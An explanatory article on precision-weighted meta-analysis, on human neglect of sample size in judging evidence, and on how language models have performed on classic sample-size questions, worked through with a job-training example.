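# Whether language models weigh evidence by its precision when they summarise findings for people

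## Precision and how findings are combined

Evidence synthesis means combining results from separate studies, polls or tests into one answer. Medicine and public policy depend on it because single studies are often too small to settle a question, and studies of the same question rarely agree. Statisticians combine the numbers using meta-analysis, which is at its core a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise estimates. People combine evidence informally whenever they read several findings and draw an overall conclusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this too.

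Some systems run an entire meta-analysis. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a set of cooperating AI agents that take a question in plain language, search the literature, extract the statistics and combine them in a meta-analysis. When asked whether messages written by language models persuade better than messages written by people, the system estimated a standardised effect of 0.143, whereas a meta-analysis by human experts had estimated 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues treat this as broad agreement because the gap is within a tolerance of 0.20 taken from earlier work on reanalysis. An official deciding whether to worry about AI persuasion might disagree, because the experts' estimate is close to zero. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to which papers the system found, rather than to the statistics.

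Most requests are simpler. An official in an employment ministry might, for example, paste three studies of a job-training programme into a chatbot and ask how much the programme raises the share of people in work. The official will probably act on the model's one-paragraph answer without redoing the calculation, so it matters a lot how much weight the model gave each study.

### Standard error and precision

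A study's estimate differs from the true value partly because of which people happened to be sampled. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the difference that sampling chance alone would produce.

For a proportion, such as the share of people who answer yes in a poll, the derivation is short. Score each person 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true share is p, one person's score has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the total over n people has variance np(1 − p). The proportion is that total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

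SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With opinion evenly split, a poll of 100 people has a standard error of 5 percentage points, a poll of 400 has 2.5, and a poll of 1,600 has 1.25. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) points out that the same rule applies to clinical trials.

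A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated a study many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard error. For a proportion p measured in n people, precision is n / (p(1 − p)), so 400 respondents give four times the precision of 100 for the same p. The precision of an average also depends on how much individual scores vary, because the squared standard error is the variance of those scores divided by n. A noisy measurement of many people can therefore be less precise than a clean measurement of a few.

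Research reports do not always print the standard error, but a reader can usually calculate it from other figures. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain how in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the reviewers' handbook published by Cochrane, an international network for reviews of health research. For a difference between groups, the standard error is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. It can also be calculated from the estimate and its P value. In their example, a conference abstract reports a risk difference of 0.03 with P = 0.008. That P value corresponds to an estimate 2.652 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.03/2.652, or about 0.011. A summariser with only abstracts can therefore often still work out the weights.

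### Why the weight is one over the squared standard error

A pooled estimate combines several estimates of the same true effect, giving each a share of the final answer called its pooling weight. If each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, and the pooling weights sum to 1, the pooled estimate is also unbiased, however precise the individual estimates are. The choice among such combinations therefore depends on which has the least variance.

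If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the pooled estimate is the sum of a² × SE² over the studies, where a is a study's pooling weight. Moving a little weight from one study to another lowers the variance by about 2a × SE² per unit of weight, using the first study's values, and raises it by the same expression using the second's. If the two amounts differ, shifting weight in one direction or the other reduces the variance. At the minimum, a × SE² must therefore be equal for every study, so each weight is proportional to the study's precision, 1/SE², which is called precision weighting. The minimum variance is one divided by the sum of the precisions, so the precision of the pooled estimate is the sum of the studies' precisions.

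Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe this rule as the basis of a very common form of meta-analysis. The proof of the rule in *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks that uses the same weights, requires uncorrelated estimates with known variances. In practice, researchers estimate the variances too, and Deeks and colleagues warn that the estimated variances may be poor when studies are small or the outcome is rare.

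### Three studies of one programme

Here are invented employment results for the official's three studies, in percentage points. A pilot compared roughly 50 people who got the training with 50 who did not. Two larger trials, one in the north of the country and one in the south, each had about 1,250 people per group.

| Study | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval | Precision | Pooling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
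| Pilot | 20 | 10 | 0.4 to 39.6 | 0.01 | 2% |
| North | 4 | 2 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 0.25 | 49% |
| South | 2 | 2 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 0.25 | 49% |

The simple mean of the three effects is 8.7 points, with a standard error of 3.5. Weighting by precision gives (0.01 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2) / 0.51, or 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1/√0.51, or 1.4. Giving the pilot equal weight therefore leaves the official with a less certain estimate than the northern trial alone would give.

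Many readers would do neither sum and would instead count the studies with significant results. The pilot and the northern trial have intervals that exclude zero, the usual standard for statistical significance, and the southern trial does not, so the count is two out of three in favour. This is vote counting, and McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call it unacceptable when the votes depend on significance. It ignores effect size and gives a study of 100 people the same weight as a study of 2,500. It also makes similar results look like a disagreement. The northern and southern estimates differ by 2 points, well within what chance produces between two trials of that size, yet only the northern trial counts in favour.

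Vote counting can become less likely to detect a real effect as studies accumulate. McKenzie and Brennan cite a result by the statisticians Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea that the chance of detection with a conventional vote count tends to zero unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. Small studies of a real but modest effect usually miss significance, and each nonsignificant result is counted as a vote against the effect. McKenzie and Brennan also note that reviewers often count votes without realising it, through phrases such as "most studies found". A chatbot's summary can easily contain the same phrase.

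### When the true effects differ

So far the three studies have been three attempts at one number. Training may really work better in the north, where perhaps more employers are hiring. Real differences between the effects that studies measure, beyond chance, are heterogeneity, and statisticians write their standard deviation as τ. A study's distance from the average effect then has two sources, its own sampling error and the peculiarity of its setting, and the variances of the two add. The weight becomes

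w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

If true effects vary with τ = 5 points, the pilot's weight is 1/125 and each large trial's is 1/29. The pilot's share of the total weight rises from 2% to 10%, and the pooled estimate rises from 3.3 to 4.8, with a standard error of 3.6. A large sample now counts for less because measuring the effect in one setting more precisely adds less and less information about effects elsewhere. As τ grows, the weights become more equal and the estimate slowly approaches the simple mean of 8.7, reaching 7.9 at τ = 20.

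Sample size alone therefore does not determine the correct weight, and the data are not always enough to determine τ. The simplest common estimator of τ, by Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird, measures how much the studies vary beyond what their standard errors predict. For these three studies, it gives τ of about 2.2 and a pooled estimate of 3.7. The usual test for heterogeneity gives P = 0.19, from which a careless reader would conclude that there is none. Deeks and colleagues caution that the test has little power when studies are few or small, and that it should not be used to choose between the two formulas.

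Whether to include τ is disputed. A programme is seldom likely to have exactly the same effect everywhere, which favours including it. But doing so shifts weight towards small studies, whose results may be inflated because disappointing pilots tend to stay unpublished. Deeks and colleagues say that in such a case the formula with τ makes the distortion worse, and they give no universal recommendation. In the example, the move from 3.3 to 4.8 comes entirely from giving the pilot more weight.

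When effects differ between places, the official also needs to know how widely they vary. The pooled estimate of 4.8 is an average over places. With τ = 5, about 95% of true local effects would lie within 9.8 points of that average, or roughly between −5 and 15. The programme could be doing harm in some districts, and the official couldn't tell this from the average alone.

### Prior beliefs as one more finding

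The official may have had an opinion about the effect before reading anything. Bayesian statistics, which treats belief as probability to be updated by evidence, includes this opinion, called a prior, in the same average. If the prior follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, it counts exactly as a study with estimate m and standard error s would. Garg (2026) gives the formula for a prior centred on zero with precision 1 in *How High Is 0.6?*, an analysis of small neural networks trained on simulated meta-analyses. If S₁ is the sum of the studies' weights and S₂ is the sum of weight times estimate, the pooled estimate is S₂/S₁ without the prior and S₂/(S₁ + 1) with it. The extra 1 is the prior's precision, which moves the estimate much closer to zero when the studies are few and noisy and hardly changes it when they are many and precise.

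An official in the ministry might have expected the programme to do nothing, give or take 2 points. That belief has precision 0.25, as much as one of the large trials. With τ at zero, combining it with the studies gives 1.7/0.76, or 2.2 points. An official with only a vague expectation of zero, give or take 20, would get 3.3, the same as with no prior. Two people can therefore read the same three studies, weigh them correctly, and still differ by a point. A model's answer may also include a prior that nobody asked for, which is one reason a single answer that looks wrong reveals little about how the model weighs evidence.

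### Four reasons to discount a finding

The standard error measures only uncertainty due to chance. There are at least three other reasons to trust a finding less, and each calls for a different response.

Bias is error that does not shrink as the sample grows. If staff at the training centre choose who gets a place, they may pick the keenest applicants, who would have found work anyway. Recruiting ten thousand more people the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias, and precision weighting would then give that estimate most of the weight in the pooled result. Reviewers using Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool therefore check how a trial's investigators generated the sequence that assigned people to groups. They have to judge how far such flaws lower the certainty of the evidence, because standard errors do not measure bias.

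Dependence is the degree to which several reports share a source of error. If two papers analyse the same trainees, the second adds much less information than its sample size suggests. Higgins and colleagues describe a common case within a single trial, where researchers compare two doses of a drug with the same placebo group and enter both comparisons. This counts the placebo patients twice and makes the result look more precise than it is. A similar error occurs when researchers assign whole schools or villages to a treatment but analyse the people as if each had been assigned separately. In both cases, the confidence interval is too narrow and the trial gets too much weight. The correction depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

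Misreporting means that a reported number differs from the one the study produced, whether by mistake or on purpose. Deeks and colleagues mention reviewers who enter a standard error in the field for a standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores. The software then divides by the square root of the sample size a second time. With 100 people in each group, the study gets 100 times its proper weight. Somebody has to notice the error and correct it, or leave the study out, because reducing the weight slightly would not fix the problem.

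These distinctions also matter for judging a model. A model that plays down the pilot because "small studies are poorly run" gets close to the right answer in this example, but it has discounted the study for bias without evidence of any. By the same reasoning, it would give too little weight to a small study of a very stable quantity with a tiny standard error.

### A test for precision weighting

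A direct way to test whether precision affects a summary is to change only the precision of one estimate and see whether the answer moves by the right amount. Suppose the pilot's effect stays at 20, the large trials stay the same, and τ is zero. The correct pooled estimate is then 3.3 when the pilot's standard error is 10, 4.3 when it is 5, and 8.7 when it is 2. If a model's answer rises only from 6 to 7 over that range, it has moved in the right direction but by less than a fifth of the correct amount.

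Holding the estimate fixed matters because in real collections of studies the striking results often come from small samples. How extreme a finding is (its strength) then varies with how much evidence stands behind it (its evidential weight), so it is hard to tell which of the two a reader is responding to. Tanboga separates them with two imagined trials in which the treatment lowers the rate of the bad outcome by 18%. With 500 patients, the interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 18% increase, so almost nothing can be concluded. With 4,500 patients, it runs from a 26% reduction to a 9% reduction, which is good evidence of benefit.

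Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether policymakers, aid staff and researchers weigh evidence by its precision. Most took part at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated the effects of hypothetical school-meal and cash-transfer programmes, saw results with randomly assigned narrow intervals, wide intervals or none, and then estimated again. The fraction of the gap between the old belief and the new result that they should close is the new result's share of the total precision. The fraction they did close differed too little between narrow and wide intervals, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect.

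Two details of that experiment apply to any test of a model. First, people responded more to precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals, so poor performance can reflect the format as much as the weighting. Second, Vivalt and Coville represent variance neglect by adding a constant to the variance of the new result, which is also what τ² does. A reader who ignores precision can therefore give the same answer as one who assumes that effects vary a great deal from place to place. For this reason, Vivalt and Coville told respondents to treat the results as replications of the same study. Without such an instruction, a model that weights the three job-training studies almost equally may be assuming that effects vary rather than ignoring precision.

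The test also has to check whether models use the rule, because they can know it without applying it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether seven models could define concepts and then apply them by classifying, generating or editing examples. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but then often failed to apply them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this to a wider gap between knowing and doing, and gives the example of a model that can define an ABAB rhyme scheme but fails to apply it. The seven models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a model that recites the formula 1/SE² on request has still shown only that it can define the rule, and the official who pasted in three studies needs the model to apply it.

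A model can also use precision weighting without stating the rule. Garg trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, only on numbers. Each example contained the estimates and sampling variances of a set of studies, but not τ², and the network had to predict the overall effect. On data like its training data, its squared error was within 3% of the error of an ideal calculation given τ². When Garg changed the data so that sampling noise outweighed heterogeneity, the error rose to between 2.1 and 2.6 times the ideal. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the network never saw τ². The rest may mean that it had learned a version of precision weighting fitted to the mix of sampling noise and heterogeneity in its training data.

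## How people weigh strong results against large samples

People, too, can know the rule about sample size and fail to use it. Psychologists have studied this failure since the early 1970s. Some of their first subjects were other psychologists, who used statistics in their own work.

### The law of small numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. The respondents then estimated how likely it was that 10 more subjects, analysed separately with a one-tailed test, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%. A more reasonable answer is about 48%, but only 9 of the 84 respondents chose a figure between 40%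 and 60%.

If the true effect is exactly what the first experiment found, halving the sample divides the expected result by √2, reducing it from 2.23 standard errors to 1.58. The threshold for one-tailed significance is 1.645, so the second group will miss it a little more often than not.

Under the law of large numbers, a very large sample will closely resemble the population it came from. Tversky and Kahneman found that their respondents seemed to expect the same of small samples, and they named this mistaken intuition the law of small numbers. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, later paid people for accurate answers about coin flips and found the same intuition. Participants overestimated how often short sequences would split evenly between heads and tails, but they also underestimated how close large samples would come to an even split. In both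 cases, they gave too little weight to sample size.

The law of small numbers also distorts how researchers compare studies. In another of the 1971 questions, a doctoral student finds a surprising effect in 40 animals (t = 2.70, where t is roughly the number of standard errors from zero). The student repeats the experiment with 20 more and gets a weaker, nonsignificant result in the same direction (t = 1.24). The most common advice, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the groups. But the difference is only about half its standard error, so it is probably noise. Most respondents also said that a second study with t = 1.70 fails to replicate a first study of the same size with t = 2.46. Pooling the two studies gives a t of about 3.0, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

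A reader who mistakes every chance difference between studies for a real one is in effect assuming a large τ, which makes the weights more equal. So the law of small numbers favours the small study in two ways, because it leads readers to overestimate that study's precision and gives them a reason to think the large study's precision hardly matters.

People without research training do no better. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) told undergraduates about two hospitals, a larger one with about 45 births a day and a smaller one with about 15. They asked which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller one, because small samples stray further from 50%. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have about 55 such days and the larger hospital about 25. Of the 95 students, 21 chose the smaller hospital,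 21 chose the larger, and 53 said the two would be about the same.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge a sample by how well it resembles the population, and resemblance doesn't depend on sample size. When they asked people how likely the average height in a group of men was to exceed six feet, people gave the same probability for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000.

Those questions involve reasoning from a known population to a sample. People reading research have to reason the other way, from a known sample to an unknown population. For that case, Tversky and Kahneman used an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third are another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, for the first person and 2⁴, or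 16 to 1, for the second. The second person should therefore be more confident that the urn is mostly red, but most people feel that the first sample is much stronger evidence because 80% is a more striking proportion than 60%.

### Strength and evidential weight

Tversky and his former student Dale Griffin measured how much people respond to each property of a sample, in work published in 1992. *Decision Under Conflict*, a manuscript that Tversky (1990) sent to the US Air Force, which funded the research, contains the results of their main experiment for each sample.

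In one study, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin. A spun coin tends to favour one side, and the students knew that this one landed on its favoured side 60% of the time, but not which side that was. They saw 12 samples of spins, each with more heads than tails, and for each sample they estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers came closest to the correct values won $20.

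The correct values follow from Bayes' rule. If the coin favours heads, each head has probability 0.6 and each tail 0.4, and if it favours tails the two figures swap. A head therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a tail divides them by 1.5. With even odds at the start, h heads and t tails give

odds = 1.5^(h − t)

Only the difference between heads and tails matters. Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 spins also differ by three, so they justify exactly the same 77%. Writing n for the number of spins and taking logarithms separates the two properties:

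log odds = n × (h − t)/n × log 1.5

Here n is the weight of the evidence and (h − t)/n is its strength. The formula multiplies them, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other.

| Heads | Spins | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 6 | 9 | 67% | 77% | 66.9% |
| 10 | 17 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
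| 5 | 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 9 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 17 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 33 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The last two columns show the pattern Tversky and Griffin predicted. People are overconfident when strength is high and evidential weight is low, as with three heads in three spins, and underconfident when strength is low and evidential weight is high, as with 19 heads in 33. In this experiment, at least, the underconfidence was much larger. The students overshot by at most 8 points but undershot by 28 points on the largest sample.

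For most of these answers, the students may well have reported the proportion of heads they saw as though it were the probability they had been asked for. In every sample that contained at least one tail, the median answer was within four percentage points of that proportion, and usually much closer. Tversky and Griffin mention that earlier researchers had observed this substitution in both chance problems and ordinary ones. The students departed from it only when every spin was heads, since an answer of 100% would plainly be wrong. In those cases they did take account of sample size, and said 85% after three spins and 92.5% after five.

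Tversky and Griffin measured this imbalance by fitting the students' log odds as a product of powers of strength and sample size. Both powers are 1 under Bayes' rule, but for the median answers they were 1.0 for strength and 0.17 for sample size. With the proportion of heads fixed, four times as many spins should multiply the log odds by four, whereas a power of 0.17 multiplies them by about 1.3.

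The power of 0.17 describes confidence in a coin's bias and may not apply to averaging studies, but it gives a sense of scale. In the job-training example, each large trial is 25 times as precise as the pilot. Raising 25 to that power would give each large trial only 1.7 times the pilot's weight, and the pooled estimate would be 6.8 points rather than 3.3.

The coin experiment helped settle an old disagreement. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and other psychologists showed people long runs of draws from urns and concluded that people are conservative, meaning that they change their beliefs too little. The researchers who answered Tversky and Kahneman's 1971 questionnaire made the opposite error and trusted small samples too much. Griffin and Tversky's account fits both results, because Edwards used large samples of moderate strength and the questionnaire used small samples with fairly strong effects.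 Since one bias can produce both errors, a test that uses only small samples, or only large ones, can be badly misleading about how a person or model weighs evidence.

Two further coin experiments in the manuscript found that people underuse other information too. One varied the prior odds, which the students knew. When the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of a heads bias and a sample of ten spins split evenly, the sample gave no evidence either way, so the right answer was still 90%. The median answer was 60%. When the odds were 9 to 1 against and eight of the ten spins were heads, the right answer was 55% and the students said 80%. The fitted powers were 0.82 for the sample and 0.35 for the prior odds. In these experiments, people gave too little weight to both sample size and prior odds, which left the proportion of heads with too much influence, so people who neglect sample size are not simply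 relying on their prior beliefs instead.

The other experiment changed the alternative hypothesis. Seven heads in 12 spins are weak evidence that a coin lands heads 60% of the time if the only alternative is a fair coin. The correct probability is then 54%. If the alternative is a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, the correct probability is 95%. The students gave 55% and 65%. They judged how well the sample fitted the hypothesis they had in mind and paid little attention to how badly it fitted the alternative. Mazor, Charles and colleagues, in *Evidence weightings in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, describe a similar bias in vision, where confidence in a decision depends more on the evidence for it than on the evidence against it.

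Most evidence in ordinary life has no countable sample size. Griffin and Tversky argued that the distinction between strength and evidential weight still applies, and their usual example was a letter of recommendation, where the warmth of the letter is its strength and the credibility of the writer is its weight. To test this, they had students interview a stranger for five minutes and then predict how both the stranger and they themselves would behave in a game of cooperation and betrayal. The students knew themselves much better, yet they were about equally confident in their predictions, at 84% for themselves and 83% for the stranger. They were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% of the time about the stranger. This fits the theory, but it is weaker support than the coin results because nobody measured strength and weight separately.

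The coin experiment tested only 16 students at one university, and the figures above are medians, which hide differences between people. A common objection to studies of this kind is that random errors can look like underconfidence when the correct answer is close to 100%, because the errors can only go one way. But random errors can't explain why the same students gave 85% to one sample and 59.5% to another when the correct answer for both was 77%.

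### Choices, markets and changing conditions

In *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, Kvam and Pleskac (2014) varied strength and weight independently in two simple perceptual tasks and measured people's choices and confidence. Judging by response times, people relied on strength and weight about equally when they chose, but they overemphasised strength when they rated their confidence. Some of the bias towards strength may therefore arise when people turn an impression into a number, after they have already used the evidence fairly well.

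Overconfidence matters more in a market, because how much a trader stakes depends on confidence, and an overconfident trader is likely to trade with somebody who knows better. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) ran two experiments with laboratory markets, reported in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*. Traders lacked the self-insight to stay out when they were biased, and market prices were biased as a result. Wealth moved steadily from people whose information had high strength and low evidential weight to people whose information had low strength and high weight.

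Massey and Wu (2005) applied the idea to situations that can change in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. For example, an investor who sees a run of poor earnings announcements has to decide whether a bear market has begun. The right reaction depends on how informative such announcements are and how often markets turn. Massey and Wu proposed that people react mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it, and they called this system neglect.

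They tested this with coloured balls. A computer drew balls from a mostly red bin that could switch permanently to a mostly blue one before any draw. After each ball, 40 people at the University of Chicago estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%, and the bins ranged from nearly alike (one 60% red, the other 40%) to very different (90% and 10%). These figures stayed on the screen throughout. The correct answers varied widely between conditions. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), a later paper on the same task, gives an example in which the first two balls are blue. The probability that the switch has happened is then 17% if the bins are nearly alike and the chance of switching is 5%, but 92% if the bins are very different and the chance is 20%.

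People adjusted to the conditions, but too little. They underreacted most when the bins were very different and switches were common, and came closest to overreacting when the bins were similar and switches were rare. A single ball should change the odds by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 9, depending on how different the bins are. In the model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers, people behaved as though the factors were roughly 2.1, 2.8 and 5.6. They gave too much weight to the least informative balls, too little to the most informative, and about the right amount to those in between. Massey and Wu ran a second experiment, with matched correct answers, to rule out random error as the explanation.

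Several teams have since found the same compression. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a study that combined the ball task with brain scans, people overestimated the value of less informative evidence and underestimated the value of more informative evidence.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found the pattern in abstract experiments, sports betting and financial markets. Their explanation is that people know which way a piece of news should move them but not how far, so they react moderately whatever its strength. "Weak" here means uninformative, not a low proportion of heads. A small sample with a dramatic result is a weak signal in this sense, and people overreact to it.

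Practice helps only a little. Massey and Wu changed the conditions after every round, which gave people little chance to learn any of them. Li and colleagues gave each of 240 students a single set of conditions for 20 rounds, paid them for accuracy and told them after each round when the switch had really happened. Of 48 comparisons between conditions, 43 still went the way system neglect predicts, as did 40 in the last four rounds. The students earned $11.05 on average, while someone applying Bayes' rule would have earned $12.95. They learned mostly when the bins were very different, so they improved least when each signal was noisy, as research findings often are.

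### Sight and touch

People combine evidence from sight and touch very well. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. The researchers made the visual image noisier in steps and measured how finely people could tell heights apart with each sense alone. This gave them the precision of each sense and hence the weight it ought to get. They then set the seen and felt heights slightly apart and inferred the weights people were using from the heights they reported.

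The weights people gave to sight and touch closely matched precision weighting. When the image was clear, sight dominated, and as Ernst and Banks added noise, people relied increasingly on touch. Judgements using both senses were also more precise than those using either alone, as the formula predicts. If errors in sight are typically half as large as errors in touch, for example, sight has four times the precision and should get 80% of the weight. People weight their senses this way without knowing the formula, yet many of them answer the question about the two hospitals incorrectly.

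Part of the difference is probably in how people get information about precision. They can see that an image is noisy, but a sample size is a separate number printed next to the result, and they have to know how to use it. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, as in Massey and Wu's experiments, people likewise read the relevant probabilities off a screen instead of learning them from observation.

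Experience must matter too. People have handled objects they can see all their lives, and they soon find out when they misjudge a height. Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, note that weather forecasters, who get immediate feedback, are an exception to the general overconfidence of experts. Somebody who reads three studies and recommends a programme may never find out whether the estimate was right. Still, Li and colleagues' 20 rounds of feedback did not eliminate system neglect, so feedback has to be plentiful or consistent to help much.

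People may favour strong results over large samples partly because a study's effect, unlike its sample size, is in the same units as the answer they have to give. Tversky's 1990 report also describes experiments on what he called compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to information in the same units as the answer. Participants who predicted companies' market value in dollars gave the previous year's dollar value twice the relative weight that participants who predicted a rank gave it. Similarly, an official who has to say how many percentage points a programme adds can average in a 20-point effect directly, but has to convert "50 people per group" into something else first.

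Kvam and Pleskac found that people also rely too much on the strength of evidence in perceptual tasks when asked how confident they are. Ernst and Banks inferred the weights people used from their judgements of height, and didn't ask how sure they were. The difference between good perception and bad statistics is therefore partly due to the studies asking different kinds of question.

### Researchers and policymakers reading studies

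Psychologists compared expert judgement with simple formulas long before anyone tested how people read research. Griffin, in *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*, describes a test in which 29 clinicians diagnosed psychosis from the scores on a personality questionnaire. Adding up four of the scores gave better predictions than the best clinician. The clinicians had the same scores but combined them less well. Griffin also stresses salience, the tendency to notice whatever is vivid or unusual. People working from memory count the cases that come to mind, while a formula counts every case.

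In *Statistical versus traditional procedures for summarizing research findings* (1980), Harris Cooper and Robert Rosenthal gave about 40 graduate students and academics the same seven studies on whether women and men differ in how long they persist at a task. Half reviewed the studies as they normally would, and the other half learned a simple way to combine the results statistically. The seven studies together supported a difference, but 73% of the people who reviewed them in their usual way concluded that there was probably or definitely no support for one, compared with 32% of those who combined the results statistically.

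The error resembles Tversky and Griffin's underconfidence, since many modest results together can be stronger evidence than they seem. It could also come from vote counting. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Cooper and Rosenthal varied the method of review but not the precision of the studies. Almost a third of the people who used the calculation still saw no support.

Salience affects reviewers as well. In *Narrative impressions of literature*, Brad Bushman and Gary Wells (2001) asked people to review a set of studies on whether similarity makes people like each other, and made some of the titles more memorable than others. When people reviewed by impression, their estimates shifted towards the results of the studies with memorable titles. Combining the results statistically protected against this. A title has no bearing on a study's precision, so the result is a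 warning that something irrelevant can have the influence that sample size should have.

Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers respond too little to precision. But Hjort, Moreira and colleagues found more encouraging results in Brazilian local government, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and valued studies with larger samples more highly. In a separate experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

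The two findings can be reconciled because they answer different questions. Paying more for a larger study shows that an official knows a larger sample should count for more, but not that the official gives sample size the right amount of weight, which is what Vivalt and Coville measured. Tversky and Griffin's students would have passed the Brazilian test too, since they were more confident after five heads in five spins than after three in three. So would most of the people in a study of school spelling tests that Tversky and Griffin describe, where 69% correctly expected a child's record over many tests to predict later results better than a single test. People commonly know that larger samples should count for more, but nearly all the experiments that measured how much more weight they gave them, using coins, balls and programme results, found that it was too little.

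The format in which precision is presented explains some of the remaining difference. The Brazilian officials were responding to sample sizes, and Vivalt and Coville's respondents also did better with sample sizes than with equivalent confidence intervals. Most people grasp that 2,500 participants are more than 100, but to use an interval they have to work out how much weight its width implies. Giving officials only sample sizes would still be a mistake when studies differ in how noisily they measure their outcomes, because only the interval reflects that noise.

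## Textbook questions and noisy measurements given to models

Researchers first tested language models for these biases by giving them the psychologists' own questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put sixteen classic questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. Six of the questions were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. The other ten were about beliefs, and three of those tested whether a model understands sample size.

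### Three questions about sample size

One of the three was Tversky and Kahneman's question about the two hospitals. Another, less famous question works the same way. Every day for a year, 25 men register for the draft at one post office and 100 at another, and a clerk at each office calculates that day's average height. The national average is 5 feet 9 inches. Which office has more days with an average of six feet or more? The expected answer is the office with 25 men, because the averages of smaller groups vary more.

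The remaining question comes from the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1979). A small urn holds 10 beads and a large one holds 100, with the same percentages of red and green in each. You draw nine times from the small urn or 15 times from the large one, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Which urn gives you the better chance of guessing the majority colour? The large urn does, because you draw from it more times. If 60% of the beads are red, most of the draws will be red 73% of the time with nine draws and 79% of the time with 15. The number of beads in the urn makes no difference, but drawing nine times from ten beads can feel like seeing nearly all of them.

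The table gives the share of correct answers from the largest model of each company.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Post offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 made the usual human error about the urns in all 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B did the same with the post offices. Running one prompt 100 times mostly shows how consistently a model answers that prompt, and a different wording might have reversed either result.

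The post-office question also has a flaw. If men's heights have a standard deviation of about 3 inches, a six-foot average is five standard errors above the mean for groups of 25 and ten for groups of 100. Neither office is likely to record even one such day in a year. A model that did this calculation could reasonably choose the option that there is no reason to expect a difference, which would be scored as wrong.

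Larger and newer models did better on the ten belief questions overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Across the four companies, newer models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer a belief question correctly than older models of similar size, and large models were about 24 points more likely than small ones of the same generation. The trend was reversed on preference questions, where the more advanced models answered more like people.

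These models came out between 2022 and 2024 and are now several generations old, so GPT-4's mistake about the urns is no reason to expect the same mistake from a current model.

### Memory or judgement

A correct answer to a famous question may come from memory. Textbooks have reprinted the hospital question for decades, usually with the answer, and language models learn from such text. Llama 3 70B seems to have relied on memory, since it usually answered the hospital question correctly but always got the post office question wrong, although the same principle answers both.

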